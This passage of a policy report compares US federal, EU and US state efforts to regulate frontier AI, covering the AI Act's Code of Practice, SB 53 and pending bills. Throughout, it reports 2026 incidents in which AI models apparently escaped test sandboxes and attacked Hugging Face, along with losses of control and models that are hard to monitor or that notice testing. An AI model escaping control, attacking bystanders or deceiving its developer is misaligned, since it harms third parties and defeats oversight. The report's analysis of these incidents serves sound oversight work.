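The task force's leaders say that companies that police themselves would still be subject to the law. Clayton says Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. Kupor told CNBC that the government would not simply wait for companies to say they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards, while officials could still verify the results and pursue enforcement.

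His plan is to coordinate agencies that can already take companies to court, including the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC. As head of the FTC, Ferguson can use powers that the task force lacks. The FTC has opened an inquiry into AI companies.

In a memo dated 13 October, the Justice Department set up its own task force to organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The task force will also write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its stated targets are foreign spies, transnational criminals, and people or companies that commit fraud or other offences. These could include a negligent developer, but the memo focuses much more on protecting American AI technology from misuse.

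Legal experts doubt that existing laws fit. *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*, in The News International, notes that product liability and anti-hacking laws were written without AI models in mind. The main federal hacking offences require someone to access a computer intentionally, but OpenAI has said nothing to suggest that it meant its models to attack Hugging Face. Product liability cases usually begin with an injured customer, whereas Hugging Face was a bystander to another company's test. Courts may adapt these laws, but the companies will not know what the law requires until a judge decides a case.

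Michael promised on 4 November that "in the next week or two" the task force would publish a list of all the laws that apply to AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A list could clarify companies' existing duties but could not create new ones.

### The argument over self-policing

The administration's main argument is about competition with China and other adversaries. Clayton says that being first will leave the United States better placed to deal with the risks. Kupor adds that rivals would keep advancing the technology if American companies slowed down. Trump has gone further, calling the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

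The competition argument is stronger against a pause than against an audit. The six companies have already agreed to hire auditors, and they wrote that the controls were critical whether or not the law required them. If they intend to keep that promise, making it law would take them little extra time. It would also stop a less careful competitor from saving money by skipping the audit.

A better argument for waiting is that nobody has settled what a good audit of a frontier model looks like. Michael warned that without a framework the public could trust, "535 legislators" might write a law that would "kill the industry". Congress could write a bad test into law and then take years to fix it. Clayton prefers to work out the methods with companies, and compares this with finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. But the Super Intelligence Force lacks the legal powers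 that the Federal Reserve and the SEC had over the firms they were talking to.

Critics think the administration is leaving the companies to judge themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants federal standards, continuous testing by government and independent experts, and audits before release. Some industry leaders have also asked for regulation, so the idea is harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry.

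Self-policing also creates a legal problem for the companies. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since competitors are not normally allowed to agree on how to run their businesses. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies allegedly coordinating to slow AI development. A statute could set the standards or explicitly allow the companies to cooperate on safety.

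### The bills in Congress

In December 2024, a House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, published 89 recommendations on AI, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Nineteen months later, in July 2026, each introduced a bill on frontier AI, but Congress has passed neither.

| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Require risk plans, incident reports and outside audits; let the commerce secretary suspend development | Introduced 23 July 2026; with the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
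| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Make developers keep a way to suspend or shut down advanced systems | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days | Introduced |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner, Schatz and Kim) | Increase federal oversight of AI risks | Introduced in the Senate before the midterms |
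| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced 9 September; not introduced by mid-September |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Permanently prohibit its development and deployment | Announced 3 September; not introduced by mid-September |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license private organisations to assess developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. No federal official clearly has that power today.

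The licensed organisations would compete for work, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose assessments proved unreliable. This threat is important because an assessor that depends on developers for business may be tempted to assess them leniently. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for such independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to intervene before a catastrophe is imminent. That is reasonable, since officials who had to prove an imminent catastrophe in court might act too late.

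*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on a combined package in November and a floor vote in December. The package would also override some state AI laws, the provision that has drawn the most opposition. In late November, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, still listed audits, incident reporting and shutdown powers among federal proposals that had not become law. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

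The next Congress will be more favourable to regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats have not settled how to organise the work, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own jurisdictions.

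Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and can veto any bill the Democrats pass. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republican senators even to send him one. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House.

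## How did the European Union get to enforceable rules, and how long did it take?

The EU took just over eight years to get from its first expert group on AI to the power to fine a frontier developer. It started with voluntary guidelines. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules.

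| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | The European Commission appoints an expert group | |
| April 2019 | The group publishes ethics guidelines | 10 |
| February 2020 | The Commission publishes a white paper | 10 |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | 14 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 8 |
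| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply | 12 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 12 |

The total is a little misleading as a measure of how long it takes to regulate frontier AI. For the first five years, the EU worked mostly on rules for other kinds of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Parliament added specific duties for developers of large general-purpose models to its draft in June 2023, and the Commission could enforce such duties about 38 months later. The last 24 of those months were waiting periods that legislators wrote into the Act.

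### From guidelines to a proposal

The Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to its 2018 expert group. Their guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight and technical robustness, but no company had to follow them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that the group's "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, had disappeared from the text under pressure from industry.

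The push for a law came from Ursula von der Leyen, who promised in July 2019, as a candidate for president of the Commission, to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. In that time she produced a white paper, a document that sets out options for discussion. More than 1,200 people and organisations responded to the consultation on it, and the Commission published its proposal for a law in April 2021. The proposal included some red lines, as Metzinger had wanted, in the form of a list of banned practices.

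### The fight over general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Ranking job applicants was a high-risk use with many duties, while filtering spam had almost none. General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because the same model can rank applicants, write poems and search software for flaws.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position, according to European Sources Online. The Council's text mentioned general-purpose AI but left most details to later Commission rules. The Parliament had another six months to react to ChatGPT, and its position of 14 June 2023 put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products.

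In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties of this kind. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and thought the law should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. They also had companies to protect, since Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were among the few European firms training large models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral while arguing publicly against the rules.

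The Parliament's negotiators thought that regulating only applications would put the burden on the wrong companies, since a hospital that builds a service on someone else's model cannot retrain it. They had the better argument on the most severe risks, because rules on applications alone leave the same gap as Britain's regulation at the point of use.

The two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have fairly light documentation duties, and only developers of the most capable models would have to address large-scale risks. France, Germany and Italy got their codes, but companies would use them to show that they were meeting a legal duty.

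Adding these rules so late does not seem to have delayed the Act much, because negotiators reached a deal within six months of the Parliament's vote. The formal steps after the deal took longer. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August, according to Practice Source's *The AI Act has been published in the EU Official Journal* (2024).

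Even then, little of the AI Act applied. The bans started on 2 February 2025, and most of the other rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (KAN, *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*, 2024). The duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on sale by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

### What developers of the largest models must do

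The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes the definition of this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affects the EU market and can spread through products built on those models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

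Suppose a company is developing a model that is unusually good at hacking. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, the company must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming. It must also assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model, perhaps by limiting who can use its hacking skills. If a serious incident happens, the company must report it to the AI Office, along with possible fixes. It must also protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack.

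The company must also notify the Commission that it has such a model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Like every other provider of a general-purpose model, it has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It does not need the Commission's permission to release the model.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, as *GPAI models*, a compliance guide, explains. Developers can estimate this number before they start training. A common rule of thumb is

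operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the line. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a popular type in 2023, could do this much work in roughly a month.

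When negotiators chose the threshold, it probably covered only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini. It is a tenth of the threshold California and New York later used, so the EU's rules cover more models. Because compute is an imperfect guide to danger, the Act lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk. It also lets the Commission designate a dangerous model below the threshold and change the threshold without a new act of the Parliament and Council.

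In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which companies these duties cover, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a company that adapts another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The guidelines came out about two weeks before the duties began to apply.

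### The Code of Practice

The requirement to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is too vague for an engineer to act on. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI provides much of the missing detail.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code as chairs and vice-chairs, among them Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. They started in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. The chairs published three drafts, collected comments on each, and held separate workshops with the model developers. Campaigners complained that this gave the companies too much influence, while some companies complained that the drafts went beyond the Act. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the work began and ten weeks after the Act's deadline.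 Developers then had about three weeks before their duties applied.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments and applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the framework, the company must define measurable levels of risk and state which levels it will accept. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead with development or release.

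This closely resembles what companies promised in Seoul. The company still chooses its own risk levels, but a regulator sees the framework and can question those choices. The company also sends the AI Office a report on each new model's risks, tests and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The office can therefore find problems soon after a release but has little chance to act beforehand.

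Several other commitments in the Code are more specific than the Act. Signatories generally have to let qualified outside evaluators test their models. They should also guard against theft by insiders. The Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, and includes sandboxes (isolated test environments) among the defences. The Act requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets the deadline at two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

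OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act's duties apply to them either way. Under *Article 55*, developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act until the EU has a formal technical standard. Meta, which has not signed, has to meet the same four duties as OpenAI and persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. A company that breaks the Code does not automatically break the law, but it loses the easiest way to show that it complies. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

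### The AI Office and its powers

The AI Office gained much stronger powers on 2 August 2026. Besides demanding information and evaluating models, it can now require a developer to correct a problem, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

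A recall works well for a model that customers reach through the developer's servers, because the developer can switch off access in Europe, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is evidently willing to impose large fines on American technology companies, despite President Trump's complaints that the EU targets them.

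Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its legal powers do. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before enforcement began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does not enforce rules, has more than a hundred technical staff. The AI Office is building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models itself.

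On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists to advise the office and national authorities, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). At the end of July the office named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could be especially useful for learning about models that a company has never released.

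### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in the last week of August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Euractiv reported them two days later in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so Mondaq's date of 29 August seems too late, at least for the first batch.

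The requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in the office's informal talks on compliance. The duty to publish these summaries had applied for a year by then, though some of the companies may have been relying on the extra time allowed for older models.

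The documents were headed "Simple request for information", which makes it less clear that companies had to answer. According to Mondaq, nobody has to answer a simple request about an AI system, such as a chatbot, but requests about general-purpose models, which rest on a separate article of the Act, are legally binding. The question has not mattered so far. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in November that every company had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

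The summer's incidents then became the main topic. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

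On 6 November the office asked both companies more specific questions: how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but had sometimes learned of cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

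The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not fined any developer of a general-purpose model or restricted any model.

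If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies will probably rely on the research exemption, whose application to incident reporting lawyers already dispute. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, models used for research before they go on the market fall outside both the Act's scope and its definition of a general-purpose model. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

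The Act's wording partly supports the Commission's position, since developers must reduce risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The companies can reply that this covers only the development of models they later sell, because a prototype that never reaches the market is not a general-purpose model under the Act. The Commission's position makes more sense as policy, since an escaped prototype would do the same damage as an escaped product. It is hard to predict whether judges would read the exemption as the Commission does.

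OpenAI could also argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive, because its models attacked Hugging Face before the Commission gained the power to issue fines on 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case against failings that continued after that date, such as an incomplete incident report or a test environment that the company still had not secured.

Some critics want the Commission to move faster. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained after the Hugging Face attack that Europe's response had been "silent". In November, three campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to back the full range of penalties. They also wanted the EU to check the compute and test results that companies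 declare, because the strictest duties depend on those declarations.

The Commission had told Tech Policy Press that it planned to continue a "constructive dialogue" with developers. A slow start is defensible for a regulator bringing its first case under an untested law, because losing in court over the research exemption would weaken every later case. But the office could evaluate a released model now without settling the exemption question.

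### The postponement of 2026

The EU has also delayed a large part of the Act, but not its rules on frontier models. The delay applies to high-risk AI, such as software used to choose job applicants, decide on credit or control safety features in machines.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, now known as the AI Omnibus, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council agreed on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July. They moved the deadline to comply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

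Supporters of the delay wanted to reduce the burden on companies and deal with problems in implementing the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The most serious problem was that the technical standards were late. A company can hardly prove that its hiring software is "accurate" and "robust" if nobody has settled how to measure this. Some member states had also not yet appointed the authorities that would check compliance.

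Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reported that Virkkunen opposed a delay in September 2025 and had earlier warned that it could undermine legal certainty. Two months later, the Commission proposed a delay. Her warning was reasonable, because companies spent eight months unsure which deadline to prepare for and got a final answer six days before the original deadline. Those that had prepared on time had spent money that slower competitors could spend later. People treated unfairly by hiring or credit systems will also wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

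The Commission wanted the new start dates to depend on when the standards were ready, with a final deadline. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This was probably the better choice. Industry experts do much of the work on the committees that write the standards, and under the Commission's plan their employers could have had more time to comply whenever the committees were slow.

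Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the amendments did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models. Developers of frontier models therefore became subject to enforcement on schedule, even though the EU had added their duties to the Act last.

The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act. It was much shorter, and the approaching August deadline gave negotiators a reason to hurry. They also used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It began to apply just over a year after the EU proposed the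 Omnibus.

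## How did US states get from expert advice to law?

California is the clearest case so far of a government that asked experts how to regulate frontier AI and then enacted much of what they recommended. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill on 29 September 2024, convened a working group, and signed a second bill exactly a year after the veto. The second bill requires much less of companies than the first would have. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that closely resemble it.

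### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered developers of the largest models and the companies that supply the computing power to train them. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the work. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the bill's provisions included a "kill switch", mandatory testing, liability for developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

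The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, and the Chamber of Commerce urged Governor Newsom to veto it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley also opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because a smaller model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said rules should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

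The lighter duties in the law Newsom signed a year after the veto probably explain his change of mind better than the complaint about size does. That law also covers only the largest models, and its main duties apply only to companies with high revenue, so its scope is if anything narrower than the vetoed bill's.

### The working group's advice

Newsom asked the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited public comments through an online form, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The final version came out on 17 June.

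In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on companies' expertise but have somebody else check their claims. They based this partly on the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research into their products. That left consumers and state lawmakers badly informed and led to years of expensive litigation. Bommasani and colleagues added that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

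Newsom had asked for evidence before regulating. The experts he chose argued that lawmakers can rely on simulations, tests and comparisons with other industries as well as on harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do terrible damage without watching one explode. The group also cited evidence that had emerged since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one study, and researchers had found that models can often tell when someone is testing them.

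### From report to statute

Wiener proposed Senate Bill 53 in January 2025, two months before the experts released their draft report. In July, a few weeks after the final report, he added its ideas on transparency and reporting to the bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for this, which seems right. Wiener had wanted a frontier AI law all along, and he learned from the report what kind of law the governor could hardly refuse to sign.

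Newsom signed the bill 104 days after the group's final report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) confirms that the bill adopts key elements of the group's advice. The bill follows some parts of that advice more closely than others.

| What the group advised | What SB 53 does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies publish information about safety practices, testing and training data | Requires a published safety framework and a report with each new model | Nothing on where the training data came from |
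| Encourage outside evaluation and protect the evaluators from legal action | Requires large developers to say how far outsiders took part | No duty to use outsiders, and no legal protection for them |
| Protect whistleblowers | Bans retaliation and lets employees sue | Protects only certain "covered employees" |
| Collect reports of harm from AI in use | Requires reports of "critical safety incidents" | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |
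| Set thresholds that can change with the technology | Requires yearly advice from a state agency on updating them | Any power for the agency to change them itself |
| Focus on risks that go beyond those of older technology | Disregards information that is already publicly available in similar form | Nothing obvious |

The most important provision SB 53 lost was the outside audit. The version that LegiPlex, a legislative database, summarised in the summer of 2025 still required large developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year, but that requirement was gone by the time the bill reached Newsom. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that he signed the bill only after its supporters had softened it to overcome industry resistance. Without the audits, most of the verification in "trust but verify" depends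 on whistleblowers and the attorney general.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 writes into state law the same threshold of 10^26 operations that President Biden's repealed executive order used (DLA Piper, 2025). The count includes any later fine-tuning. The $500 million revenue test for "large" developers includes their affiliates' revenue.

The law is about "catastrophic risk", which has a precise definition in the text published by Counsel Stack. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

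- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, which Counsel Stack reproduces, including the theft of unreleased models and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around the people supervising it. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

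That last duty covers unreleased models. A prototype such as the one that attacked Hugging Face should therefore appear in a confidential summary, but only if its developer assessed the catastrophic risk of using it internally.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and within 24 hours if the incidents pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour reports go to an appropriate authority, which may be the police.

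SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks but does not prescribe any standard, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models or require companies to stop developing or releasing them. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, much as the Seoul signatories could let their approaches "evolve".

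The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a smaller share for companies with higher revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, but a single fine would matter little to a company the size of Google.

### The first year

The first big test of the reporting duty was the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, which OpenAI did not have to report. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

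Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They think the attack arguably involved deception outside such a test, but that the higher risk would be hardest to show because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

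KQED gives a simpler reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is less convincing because the exclusion is for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack.

The definition of a reportable incident defeats part of the purpose of reporting. A company must work out whether an incident reveals a greater risk of catastrophe before it has to report it, but the state may need the report to answer that question. Even a compulsory report could have been very short, because the official form requires little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use.

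It is not publicly known whether any developer has reported an incident under SB 53. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature its first annual summary by 1 January 2027, and the figures will be anonymous.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI does not appear to rely on SB 53 either, since the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only older, general laws. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the older laws probably offered an easier case. Under SB 53, the state would have to connect OpenAI's statements to a danger of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and the company could defend itself by showing that its statements were reasonable and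 made in good faith.

The investigation behind the lawsuit produced information that the reporting duty apparently had not. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control during testing. Bonta's count of 80 incidents refers to these, not to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. His office says OpenAI has still not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A state also needs people who can understand the answers, and in late 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

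### New York and Illinois

Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) suggested that other states might follow California, and two large ones have.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly adds faster reporting and a specialised supervisor within the state's financial regulator. Its longest reporting deadline is 72 hours, the same as SB 1047 would have set. An early text of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, required a developer to adopt a written safety protocol before releasing a model and to keep an unredacted copy until five years after withdrawing the model. An investigator could then compare the company's public statements with its unredacted protocol.

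Illinois' Senate Bill 315 includes the audit requirement that California dropped. Large developers will need an independent compliance audit every year from 2028, according to Tam, the Baker McKenzie lawyer. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

Suppose a company's framework promises that its test machines are not connected to the internet, but nobody has checked them for a year. In California, the attorney general would probably find out only after an accident or from a whistleblower. New York's officials would hear sooner if a model escaped and the escape met the definition of an incident. In Illinois, an auditor should find the problem even if nothing has gone wrong. But an auditor who checks compliance with the framework can do little if it never promised isolated test machines.

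Another problem, according to Arnold and Llerena, is that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal use of their models. A warning to an Illinois state office about a dangerous unreleased model would be of limited use if federal security officials could not see it.

### California returns to verification

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside verification. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent audits that check AI systems against state law. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the second bill, said the industry cannot "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

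Despite that headline, the report's description of the two laws includes no requirement that frontier developers hire auditors. The laws seem only to set rules for the profession. Setting those rules first makes sense if Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028, because the same few companies could then hire auditors who already meet California's standards. California went further on child safety. Another law Newsom signed that month requires independent audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

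Newsom also signed an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, CBS News reported. SB 1047 would have required something similar two years earlier. Wiener had predicted in February 2026 that mandatory audits could return under California's next governor.

### Why some companies changed sides

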